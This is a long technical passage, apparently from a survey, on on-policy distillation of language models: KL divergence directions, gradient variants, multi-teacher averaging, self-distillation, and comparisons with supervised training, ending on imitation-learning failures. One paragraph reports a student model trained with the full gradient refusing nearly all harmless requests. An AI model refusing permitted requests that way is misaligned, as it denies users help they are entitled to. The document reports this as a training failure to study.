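Nearly all the penalty falls on the first token. The rest of the name gets positive scores because the teacher would also write it after "Alfred". Thinking Machines gives a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

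The score, averaged over the tokens the student might choose at a prefix, equals minus the reverse KL. This average is therefore never positive, and the update lowers reverse KL at the prefixes the student reaches. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which most tokens had negative scores at the start of training, so learning depended heavily on a small group of tokens with positive scores. Some of these were common filler words that contributed little to the answer.

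The score in step 3 uses one token per prefix. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) distinguishes this from computing the KL over the full vocabulary or over a shortlist of probable tokens. Full distributions take a lot of memory, since a 10,000-token solution with a vocabulary of 128,000 requires 1.28 billion probabilities from each model. The one-token score requires only 10,000, but according to *KL for a KL* (2026), it is noisy enough to make training unstable. It can also become extremely negative. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces training failures to tokens that the teacher gives almost no probability.

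Fu and colleagues compromise by comparing the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens at each prefix, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to sum to 1. This also helps when the models divide text into tokens differently. For example, both may write the same marker before their reasoning but split it into different tokens, so the teacher gives the student's first token a very low probability even though the text is identical.

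### Similarities to DAgger and reinforcement learning

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* as imitation learning with a teacher that answers queries. Like DAgger, it trains on the student's own states, but the teacher provides probabilities instead of a single action, and the program normally discards each batch of text after using it rather than keeping it for later rounds. Each update treats the student's text as fixed, so the gradient doesn't pass through the sampling step. Agarwal and colleagues found that this makes training stable and efficient.

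The program looks like reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines built its version by changing one line of a reinforcement learning program, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats the token score as an advantage. But ordinary reinforcement learning may give a 1,000-token answer a single reward at the end, whereas here every token gets its own score, even if the student never finishes the answer. By the earlier information test, this is still imitation, because the score measures whether the teacher would have written the token, not whether the answer is correct.

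An identity in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) makes the connection exact. For any reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the student before training,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}\big[\log q(v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\big].$$

Minimizing reverse KL is the same as maximizing a reward for tokens that the teacher favors more than the reference does, minus an equally weighted penalty for moving away from the reference. If a developer gives the reward more weight, the ideal student moves further from the reference than the teacher does. For example, if the reference gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, doubling the weight on the reward raises the target to 0.94. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the teacher differs from the reference in a good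 way.

### Ignoring the effect on later prefixes

The usual update ignores the fact that writing "Alfred" changes every later prefix, since each token's score depends only on the two models' probabilities at that position. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that such an update follows only part of the gradient of the reverse KL between whole outputs. The full gradient gives each token the sum of its own score and all later ones:

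$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big(\sum_{j=h}^{H} A_j\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})$$

In the table above, this would raise the score of "Alfred" from −4.61 to −3.99, because the two models make fairly similar predictions about what comes next.

One reason to leave out the later scores is that they make the update noisier. Fu and colleagues prove that the worst-case variance of the full update, which includes these scores, grows with the fourth power of the output's length, compared with the square for the usual update. Thinking Machines tried including later scores and saw no improvement.

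The full gradient can also move the student in a bad direction. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that at each prefix it pulls the student toward an altered teacher,

$$\tilde q(v) \;\propto\; q(v)\, e^{-K(v)},$$

where $K(v)$ is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's continuations after token $v$. Tokens that lead to easily matched text gain probability, even if the teacher rarely chooses them. Suppose a teacher starts to answer a request 90% of the time and refuses 10%. A refusal is short and predictable, so $K$ might be 0.5 after a refusal and 4 after the start of a real answer. The altered teacher then refuses 79% of the time.

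Strauss and colleagues observed this effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter student. After training with the full gradient, it refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5%. Students trained with the usual update didn't have this problem.

The altered target may be sensible when a student will never be able to finish a difficult proof, because it steers the student toward an easier method. But $K$ depends on the student's current ability, so early in training it can steer the student away from answers it would soon have learned to complete.

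Ignoring later prefixes has its own drawback. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop of repeated text. The teacher also predicts more repetition from such a prefix, so each repeated token scores well. The token that started the loop may get a low score, but the usual update does not connect it with the thousands of useless tokens that follow.

### Choosing the rollouts and the divergence separately

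Piskorz and colleagues give two reasons why the student's rollouts usually come with reverse KL and the teacher's with forward KL. First, these pairings are how the KL between whole outputs splits into tokens:

| | Forward KL at each prefix | Reverse KL at each prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rollouts | Adds up to forward KL between whole outputs | Adds up to neither |
| Student's rollouts | Adds up to neither | Adds up to reverse KL between whole outputs |

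Second, if the program uses only one token per prefix, a token sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL, and one sampled from the student gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL. The other combinations are still possible when full distributions are available. For example, Agarwal and colleagues define their basic on-policy loss with forward KL.

The direction matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly or doesn't yet. Suppose a teacher describing a house chooses "big" with probability 0.495, "large" with 0.495 and "loud" with 0.01. The table compares two imperfect students.

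| Student's probabilities for "big", "large", "loud" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The first student is closer to the teacher by forward KL, even though it writes "loud" a third of the time. Most of the second student's forward KL comes from giving "large" a probability of only 0.09. The second student is closer by reverse KL. It has lost most of the teacher's variety but makes no more mistakes than the teacher. The second student is clearly better for a single answer, but a developer who plans to sample many answers and choose among them might worry about the lost variety.

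The two directions also produce different updates. For forward KL, the push on a token's raw score is the teacher's probability minus the student's. For reverse KL, it is

$$\pi(v)\left[\log \frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)\right].$$

Under reverse KL, a token that the student almost never writes gets almost no push, because of the factor $\pi(v)$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The push on that token is 0.899 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL. Strauss and colleagues prove that the push under reverse KL can be very small even when the two models are far apart. This matters most when the teacher has knowledge that the student lacks entirely, such as the commands of a software library released after the student.

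### Mixing the teacher's prefixes with the student's

A weak student may write text that is too poor to be worth correcting. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues start from students that have already trained on gold outputs. Their general loss can also mix the two sources,

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[D(y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[D(y)\big],$$

where $D(y)$ is the average divergence between the models over the prefixes in $y$, in whichever direction the developer prefers, and λ is the share of student-written outputs.

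Xing and colleagues combine teacher and student text within one output. The teacher writes the beginning, which the student learns with forward KL, and the student writes the rest. For each token in the student's part, the program uses the ordinary score with probability $\min(q/\pi, 1)$, and otherwise uses forward KL over the teacher's most probable tokens. "Alfred" in the earlier table would have only a 1% chance of receiving its score of −4.61. The other 99% of the time, the student would learn what the teacher would have written instead, which is more useful than a large penalty. "Russel" would always keep its ordinary score.

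Another mixture trains agents that use software tools without running the tools during training. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) call this method Offline-MOPD in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. The student reads a recorded history of the teacher's work and writes only the next response. The teacher's probabilities provide the training signal for that response, which is never carried out. The next example returns to the recorded history, so the student learns from its own wording within a turn but never sees the results of its own actions.

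### Several teachers at once

Developers increasingly train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and tool use, and then combine them in one student. If several teachers $q_i$ have weights $w_i$ on a prompt, the direction of the divergence determines how to average them. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal students are

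$$\pi_{\text{forward}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(y), \qquad \pi_{\text{reverse}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i q_i(y)^{w_i},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Forward KL leads to an ordinary weighted average, and reverse KL to a geometric one, which averages the logarithms.

One example has ten possible responses, only one of them correct. One teacher, an expert with a weight of 0.9, gives the correct response a probability of 0.99. A second teacher has a weight of 0.1. Each teacher divides its remaining probability evenly among the wrong responses.

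| Second teacher's probability for the correct response | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a pure guess) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.89 | 0.38 |

If the second teacher gives every answer the same probability, the geometric average mostly preserves the expert's answer. But if the second teacher is confidently wrong, the average can give the expert's answer almost no probability, even when the second teacher has a small weight. Di and colleagues suggest that this could explain why on-policy distillation sometimes preserves old skills and sometimes breaks down. A response can have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰ without containing any very unlikely token, since 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each are enough.

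The geometric average can also favor a wrong opening in long responses. Suppose the expert chooses the right first token 99% of the time and is then equally sure of each later token. After the wrong first token, it chooses evenly between two options at every step. The second teacher always chooses evenly. With the same weights as before, the forward-KL student starts correctly 94% of the time at any length, but the reverse-KL student starts with the wrong token more often than not once responses reach 68 tokens. The wrong opening leads to a huge number of possible continuations, and the geometric average raises their combined weight.

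This last result describes the ideal student for whole outputs, but the usual on-policy update has a different target. The update ignores later prefixes, so it averages only the teachers' probabilities for the first token, which gives the right token about 98% of the time.

Averaging may also be rare in practice. In the setup that Xie and colleagues study, each prompt belongs to one area, and only that area's expert scores the student's response. The total loss adds the losses from each area, so two teachers never give conflicting scores for the same prompt. But Di and colleagues point out that the original version of the student can act as a second teacher when developers penalize the student for moving away from it, so averaging matters in that case even with one expert.

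### A teacher that has seen a demonstration

A developer who has gold outputs but no stronger model can use one model as both teacher and student. In the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher's prompt contains the question, a demonstration of a good response and an instruction to answer in its own way, including its thinking. The student's prompt contains only the question. The student writes an output $y$, and the loss compares the two sets of predictions at each of its prefixes:

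$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h}) \,\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<h})\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the demonstration, θ is the student's weights and φ is the teacher's. A demonstration normally provides labels only for its own prefixes, but a teacher conditioned on $c$ can provide them for any prefix the student writes. For example, if the student starts with "Alfred", a teacher with "Charles Darwin" in its context may give a high probability to a correction.

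The method assumes that a model shown a demonstration behaves much like an ideal version of itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task that requires choosing the right software command. A 7-billion-parameter model got 42% right by itself and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. The 100% alone means little because the demonstration contains the answer, but they also examined 50 of the model's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher, which is the model with the demonstration in its prompt, was also closer to the original model than a student trained directly on the demonstrations was (a KL divergence of 0.68 instead of 1.26), so a student learning from the teacher had less to change.

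If the teacher's weights stay fixed, the teacher doesn't benefit from what the student learns, but if they are always identical to the student's, small random changes can feed back on themselves until training fails. Shenfeld and colleagues instead set the teacher's weights to a moving average of the student's recent weights. They derive the method with reverse KL, as in the formula above, but report that forward KL worked best in practice.

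Other versions change the teacher's input or how closely the student follows the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes *on-policy self-distillation*, which can give the teacher the correct answer to a mathematics problem instead of a full demonstration. *iSDFT* (2026) treats the teacher's predictions as a direction for improvement and trains the student toward a softened version of them.

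A model that acts as its own teacher is limited by how well it can learn from its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than ordinary training on the demonstrations. The student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. Because the teacher has a passage in its prompt, it may begin with "Based on the text", and the student sometimes learns to do the same when there is no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppress this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they describe as a workaround.

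## Does training on the student's own outputs work better?

On-policy distillation trains the student in the states it will reach in use, but the student must generate new text throughout training and the teacher must score all of it. Training on stored teacher outputs requires neither. In early results, the on-policy method appeared to work better and use much less compute. Most controlled comparisons from 2026 found a smaller advantage or none, except when the teacher was weaker than the student.

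### The results that made the method popular

Much of the enthusiasm for training on the student's own outputs comes from Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, whose figures Thinking Machines reproduces. Every model in the comparison had first trained on teacher outputs. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher outputs only | 55.0% | Not reported |
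| Teacher outputs, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Teacher outputs, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. But unlike reinforcement learning, it needs an existing strong teacher. The table also doesn't include a student that simply trained on more teacher outputs.

Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with supervised training. It first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. Thinking Machines estimated that supervised training would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and that this would take 9 times as much computation as the on-policy run, or 30 times as much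 if the developer also had to generate the answers.

Nobody ran the training on 2 million prompts, though. The estimate extends a trend in which each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by a constant factor, and that trend might stall, according to the post. Other models of this size have passed 70% by training on teacher outputs, so the target is realistic, but how much training it would take is a guess.

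In a second experiment with a cleaner design, the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the original one. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, which reduced total computation by a factor of 50 to 100. Scoring every token therefore passes on a skill very quickly once some model has it, but the teacher first had to learn the skill through reinforcement learning.

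Large developers now use both approaches. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that combine several experts through on-policy distillation. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead train on text that the experts generated.

### A better-tuned competitor

Xie and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had compared on-policy distillation with poorly tuned supervised training. In their main experiments, they made several expert teachers by training copies of the student's starting model with reinforcement learning, each in one area. One set of experts covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three tasks for agents: household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and database queries. They repeated the experiments with four starting models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

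The supervised students trained only on successful teacher outputs. Each method also had its own *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Changing the rate alone shifted the supervised students' validation scores by up to 11.3 percentage points. The best rates for methods that used teacher outputs were about five times as high as those for on-policy methods, so a study that uses the same rate for both can easily put one of them at a disadvantage.

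With this tuning, the methods performed about equally well. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Gains recovered" is the student's improvement over the starting model as a share of the experts' improvement.

| Experts | Method | Gains recovered | Training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | Supervised | 98.2% | 26 |
| Mixed skills | On-policy | 97.9% | 383 |
| Agent tasks | Supervised | 99.0% | 18 |
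| Agent tasks | On-policy | 99.3% | 416 |

On-policy distillation took about 15 times as many GPU-hours as training on teacher outputs with one set of experts, and 23 times as many with the other. Generating the student's outputs took most of that time. The figures leave out the compute used to produce the teacher outputs, which a developer can generate once and reuse across many training runs.

Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons, tuning the learning rates separately and filtering the teacher outputs. The table shows the lead of on-policy distillation in percentage points, with the comparisons named after the methods they tested.

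| Comparison | Published lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Tuning and filtering don't explain all of this. In the TCOD comparison, the published supervised score was 28.8, but a first attempt to reproduce it already gave 65.7. In the SKD comparison, filtering slightly lowered the supervised score. For three of the four, the researchers also tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, which may have raised the scores of both methods.

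The main experiments were also an easy case. The experts and the student had so much in common that combining the experts' weight changes, without further training, recovered 99% of the gains at 8 billion parameters. A tie under those conditions is weak evidence about how the methods compare when the teachers differ more from the student.

The methods did differ when the student had 1.7 billion parameters and the experts had 8 billion. On the agent tasks, the supervised student recovered 99.3% of the experts' gains, while the on-policy student recovered only 73.3%. But the supervised student lost 14.8 points on tasks outside its training, compared with 3.3 for the on-policy student.

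### Varying one choice at a time

A typical comparison of the two methods changes both the source of the rollouts and the direction of the KL. Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations at two learning rates. Their main experiments used Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters and Llama students with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target.

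The source of the rollouts made little difference to accuracy. The best on-policy combination averaged 72% over the three tasks, and the best off-policy combination averaged 73%. The direction of the KL mattered more. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% with either kind of rollout and either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

The difference between the two updates explains much of this. The gradient on a token's logit can't exceed 1 in size under forward KL but has no limit under reverse KL, so changing a small share of the prefixes can change a reverse-KL update enormously. When the researchers generated rollouts from blends of the teacher and the student, forward KL worked about equally well across the blends, but reverse KL at the lower learning rate did much better when the rollouts resembled the student's.

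Student rollouts did help on harder puzzles. Students trained on three-number puzzles solved 10% to 15% more four-number puzzles if they had trained on their own rollouts, whichever KL they used. But the advantage didn't reliably last. After further reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students trained on teacher rollouts, even though some of them had started near 0%.

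Combining student rollouts with reverse KL also made the student less likely to pick up the teacher's habits. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained with this combination mostly kept writing in English, while those trained with the other three combinations switched almost completely to Spanish. This is probably because the teacher still gives English continuations a reasonable probability after an English prefix, and reverse KL doesn't require the student to cover the Spanish ones as well.

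The teachers' responses in these tasks averaged 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had few tokens over which to compound. In a test with mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, training on student rollouts with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy, but the researchers ran each condition only once.

### Reusing the student's first attempts

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student needs to keep writing new responses during training. In the alternative, the untrained student writes one response to each prompt, the teacher scores these responses once, and the student trains on them repeatedly. The loss is the same as in on-policy distillation, but after the first update the responses come from an older version of the student.

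The comparison covered 17 pairs of teachers and students on competition mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. By the end of training, the students trained with stored rollouts scored higher in 14 pairs, by up to 13 points. Their training was also up to 11.4 times faster.

Stored rollouts won 14 of the 17 pairs, but their advantage was consistent only with a Qwen3 student, where they won all 11. In the other six pairs, each method won three, and no lead was larger than 2.6 points.

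Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern by *overlap*, the share of the 64 most probable next tokens that the teacher and student have in common. Stored rollouts helped most where overlap was low, with a correlation of −0.73. But every pair with a Qwen3 student had an overlap of 70% or less, and every other pair had about 70% or more. The results therefore don't show whether the pattern comes from overlap or from some other peculiarity of the Qwen3 models.

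The researchers give evidence of how on-policy training went wrong. In poorly matched teacher-student pairs, the student's new rollouts became longer and less like anything the teacher would write. Raising the length limit made the results worse for a pair with low overlap and better for one with high overlap. A better starting point didn't prevent the problem, because when low-overlap students switched from stored rollouts to new ones, the students' accuracy moved toward the level of those that had used on-policy distillation from the start.

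Stored rollouts work only if the student can already write reasonable solutions. On-policy distillation did better with a base model that had no instruction tuning. Both methods used a single learning rate in every pair, so on-policy training might have stayed stable at a different one.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Reinforcement learning takes less compute on a small model than on a large one, so a developer might train a small expert and use it to teach a large student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The smallest expert solved 39.8% of the test problems. Its 14-billion-parameter student solved 77.7% after on-policy distillation, but scored 28.4 points lower when it trained on the expert's outputs. When teacher and student were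 the same size, the difference was less than a point.

Supervised training did so badly here because it taught the large model to make the small model's mistakes. A single pass over the small expert's outputs lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score by 32 points, leaving it close to the expert's own. The student must therefore have started at about 72%, and on-policy distillation added only about 6 points. Most of the 28-point gap comes from ability the student lost during supervised training.

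Checking the teacher's samples for correctness would probably have narrowed the gap. The supervised students trained on them unfiltered, and more than half of the smallest expert's answers to the test problems were wrong.

In theory, on-policy distillation also trains the student to match the teacher. The student keeps its advantage only because training moves it gradually from its own starting point. Students of the smallest expert did get worse after reaching a peak, and the scores above are the highest in each run, so a developer would need held-out problems to know when to stop. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the large student still gave better results than any method with a weak teacher.

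### Why a good teacher can give bad advice

On-policy distillation removes the student's distribution shift but creates one for the teacher, which has to continue text it would not have written. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Meet Students Where They Are* by giving a teacher part of a student's solution to finish. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the student was the corresponding base model, which solved 12.5% of the problems by itself.

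| Share of the student's solution given | Original teacher | Teacher after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

Some decline is unavoidable, because a teacher given the student's complete solution would have nothing left to write and would score exactly what the student scored. But the last column shows that much of the decline was avoidable. There, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to complete the student's partial solutions, rewarding correct final answers. The teacher then did far better on the same prefixes, though somewhat worse on problems it solved from the beginning.

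The adapted teacher also produced a better student. After on-policy distillation, the student's accuracy was 35.3% with the adapted teacher, 31.5% with the original teacher, and 32.0% with a teacher that had the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run. The experiment also didn't test the teacher on continuing its own partial solutions, so it can't show whether the difficulty comes from the student's writing or from the length of the prefix.

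Two other studies suggest that it matters whether the student or the teacher wrote the preceding text. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher continued each other's prefixes. Longer prefixes from the teacher made the student more accurate, while longer prefixes from the student made the teacher less accurate. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two equally long continuations from the same point in a student's text, one by the teacher and one by the student. The teacher's next-token predictions became more certain over the course of its own continuation, but not over the student's.

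The more of an answer the student has already written, the less a teacher can improve it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, let a teacher take over student solutions that ran to more than 16,000 tokens. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. In many solutions this long, the student had probably already gone wrong, so the figures may exaggerate the decline for ordinary answers.

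The same researchers also saw the effect in training. Response limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while training with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable. In the run with the longest limit, the student's choices first became erratic at the end of its responses, and this spread toward the beginning as training continued.

Still, a teacher that can't finish a solution may give useful advice about individual tokens. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, trained students on two sets of 7,000 problems, one that the teachers had solved and one that they had failed. With one teacher, the student gained 13.4 points from the solved problems and 13.7 from the failed ones. With another, it gained 0.2 and 1.2. The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether the teacher knew the answers. (The researchers sorted the problems by a single attempt,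 so the teachers could probably have solved some of the "failed" ones on another try.)

Choosing a teacher by its test scores is therefore risky. Li et al., Zhang et al. and Yang et al. all tried to improve the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same training process. The teacher scored well above the student, but the student gained nothing or less than one point. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had received additional reinforcement learning worked much better.

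They disagree about the reason. Li and colleagues argue that the larger model had no new skills to pass on. Yang and colleagues think the student mainly learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open, and that it already matched the larger teacher at this. Zhang and colleagues point out that the teacher's lead over the student fell from 17 points to 7 when the teacher had to continue the student's work. In their experiment, training the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning produced about 70% of the improvement that adapting it to the student's prefixes did. This result fits the first two explanations better than the third.

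### Does on-policy data reduce forgetting?

Training a model for one task often makes it worse at others. Two papers from 2025, *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* by Chen and colleagues, argue that models forget less when they train on their own outputs. Piskorz and colleagues object that much of the evidence for this compares supervised training with reinforcement learning, and the two methods also differ in objective, feedback and learning rate.

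In their own experiments, the learning rate explained most of the forgetting. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by no more than 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the rollouts made little difference, though teacher rollouts usually caused slightly less forgetting than student rollouts at the same rate. With forward KL, students could be trained at the lower rate without losing accuracy on the task they were learning.

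Thinking Machines also found that training a model on its own outputs doesn't prevent forgetting. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way with log loss, its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and the stored outputs then no longer match its distribution.

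Xie and colleagues' results with larger experts seem to support the older claim, since the supervised student lost far more on other tasks. But the on-policy student also learned much less from its teachers. The supervised methods generally used higher learning rates too, because the researchers chose the rates for accuracy on the target tasks. Nobody has tested how much a supervised student would learn from these teachers, and how much it would forget, at a lower rate. When the experts were the same size as the student, the average losses were much closer, at 3.6 points for supervised training and 2.5 for on-policy distillation.

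On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model lost in earlier training. Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents mixed with ordinary conversations, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then brought that score back up to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. Thinking Machines' post doesn't report a similar recovery stage using stored outputs from the original model, so it is unclear whether the student had to generate its own text for this to work.

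### Which differences explain the disagreements

The most obvious contradiction is over compute. Thinking Machines estimated that on-policy distillation needed 9 to 30 times less than supervised training, while Xie and colleagues found that it needed 15 to 23 times more. The figures measure different things: the first covers raising a score from 60% to 70% after training on 400,000 examples had produced the easy gains, while the second covers complete training runs in which the supervised student needed relatively little data. The first also counts arithmetic operations, which don't reflect how slowly a model generates text one token at a time.

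The teacher's strength relative to the student explains why Bao and colleagues found a large advantage for on-policy training and Xie and colleagues found none. The methods were nearly equal in Bao and colleagues' study too when the teacher and student were the same size.

Teacher strength also explains much of the conflicting advice about a *cold start*, in which the student trains on teacher outputs before on-policy distillation begins. Li and colleagues found that it helped a base model learn from a larger teacher. Bao and colleagues found that it lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's score by 19.4 points when the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters. Teacher strength doesn't explain a result from Zhao and colleagues, who tried a cold start before training on stored student rollouts. Their teachers were much stronger than the students, which were already instruction-tuned, yet the cold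 start lowered the final score from 39.8% to 30.0% in one teacher-student pair and from 57.4% to 52.2% in another.

Zhao and colleagues found that training on stored teacher rollouts worked worse than training on stored student rollouts, but they used a reverse-KL loss for both. Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL is fragile on teacher rollouts. Since neither result involves maximum-likelihood training on teacher rollouts, Zhao's finding doesn't contradict the good results of supervised training elsewhere.

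Task length doesn't explain the disagreements, although the argument about compounding errors suggests it should. Student rollouts may have had an advantage on the mathematics test with longer solutions. But supervised training matched on-policy distillation on multi-turn agent tasks, and longer rollouts made on-policy training worse for some pairs of models.

Teacher size doesn't explain the conflicting results either. In the main experiments by Xie and colleagues, supervised students learned much more from larger experts than on-policy students did. In their reruns of SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, which also used larger teachers, on-policy distillation matched supervised training or did slightly better. The tasks and models differed, but no experiment has isolated which difference matters.

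## Failures caused by what demonstrations do not show

A demonstration records what the teacher did in each state, but not which part of the scene the teacher was reacting to, what else the teacher knew, or whether a choice was a mistake. A student can therefore fail even in states that the demonstrations cover well, which makes these failures different from compounding errors. More data and teacher queries fix only some of these failures.

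### Copying a side effect of the action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network's input shows only the road. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is only an effect of braking.

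Suppose a 30-second drive is recorded as 600 steps, and the driver brakes once, for one second. The rule "brake if the brake light is already on" matches the driver on 598 steps, failing only on the step where braking starts and the step just after it ends. But a student that drives by this rule never brakes, because nothing turns the light on. Its first mistake comes on an ordinary road with a pedestrian ahead, before it has drifted anywhere unfamiliar.

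To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained students on three Atari games, a simulated hopping robot and MountainCar, in which a weak car must climb a hill. Some students also saw the teacher's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the students predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra information improved the held-out loss but lowered the score, so held-out loss ranked the students in the wrong order. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, by contrast, held-out loss tracked reward closely.

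De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained students in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and also gave some of them the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

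The recordings contain evidence against the brake-light rule, because every stop begins with the driver braking while the light is off. However, only one step in 600 is of this kind, and recording more drives doesn't change that proportion, so more data can help, but only slowly.

Querying the teacher works better. When the student drives toward a pedestrian with the light off, the teacher still answers "brake", so the light stops being a good predictor of braking. DAgger needed hundreds of these queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. De Haan and colleagues found a less demanding method. They trained one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and compared the total rewards. Tens of runs were enough on both tasks, while GAIL needed about 1,500 on the hopping robot. Their method requires inputs that represent causes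 and side effects separately, which raw camera images don't.

Other remedies need no teacher. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets students that repeat the previous action, using only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues choose a task's starting state to work out which inputs to hide from the student. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the teacher uses.

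### Asserting what the student cannot know

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that a student will state things it cannot know if its teacher knew more than it does. For example, a station clerk might look at the departure board while answering passengers who ask by chat which of four platforms their train leaves from. The clerk names the right platform 90% of the time and writes "let me check" the other 10%. The chat logs don't include the board, and the platforms change at random from day to day.

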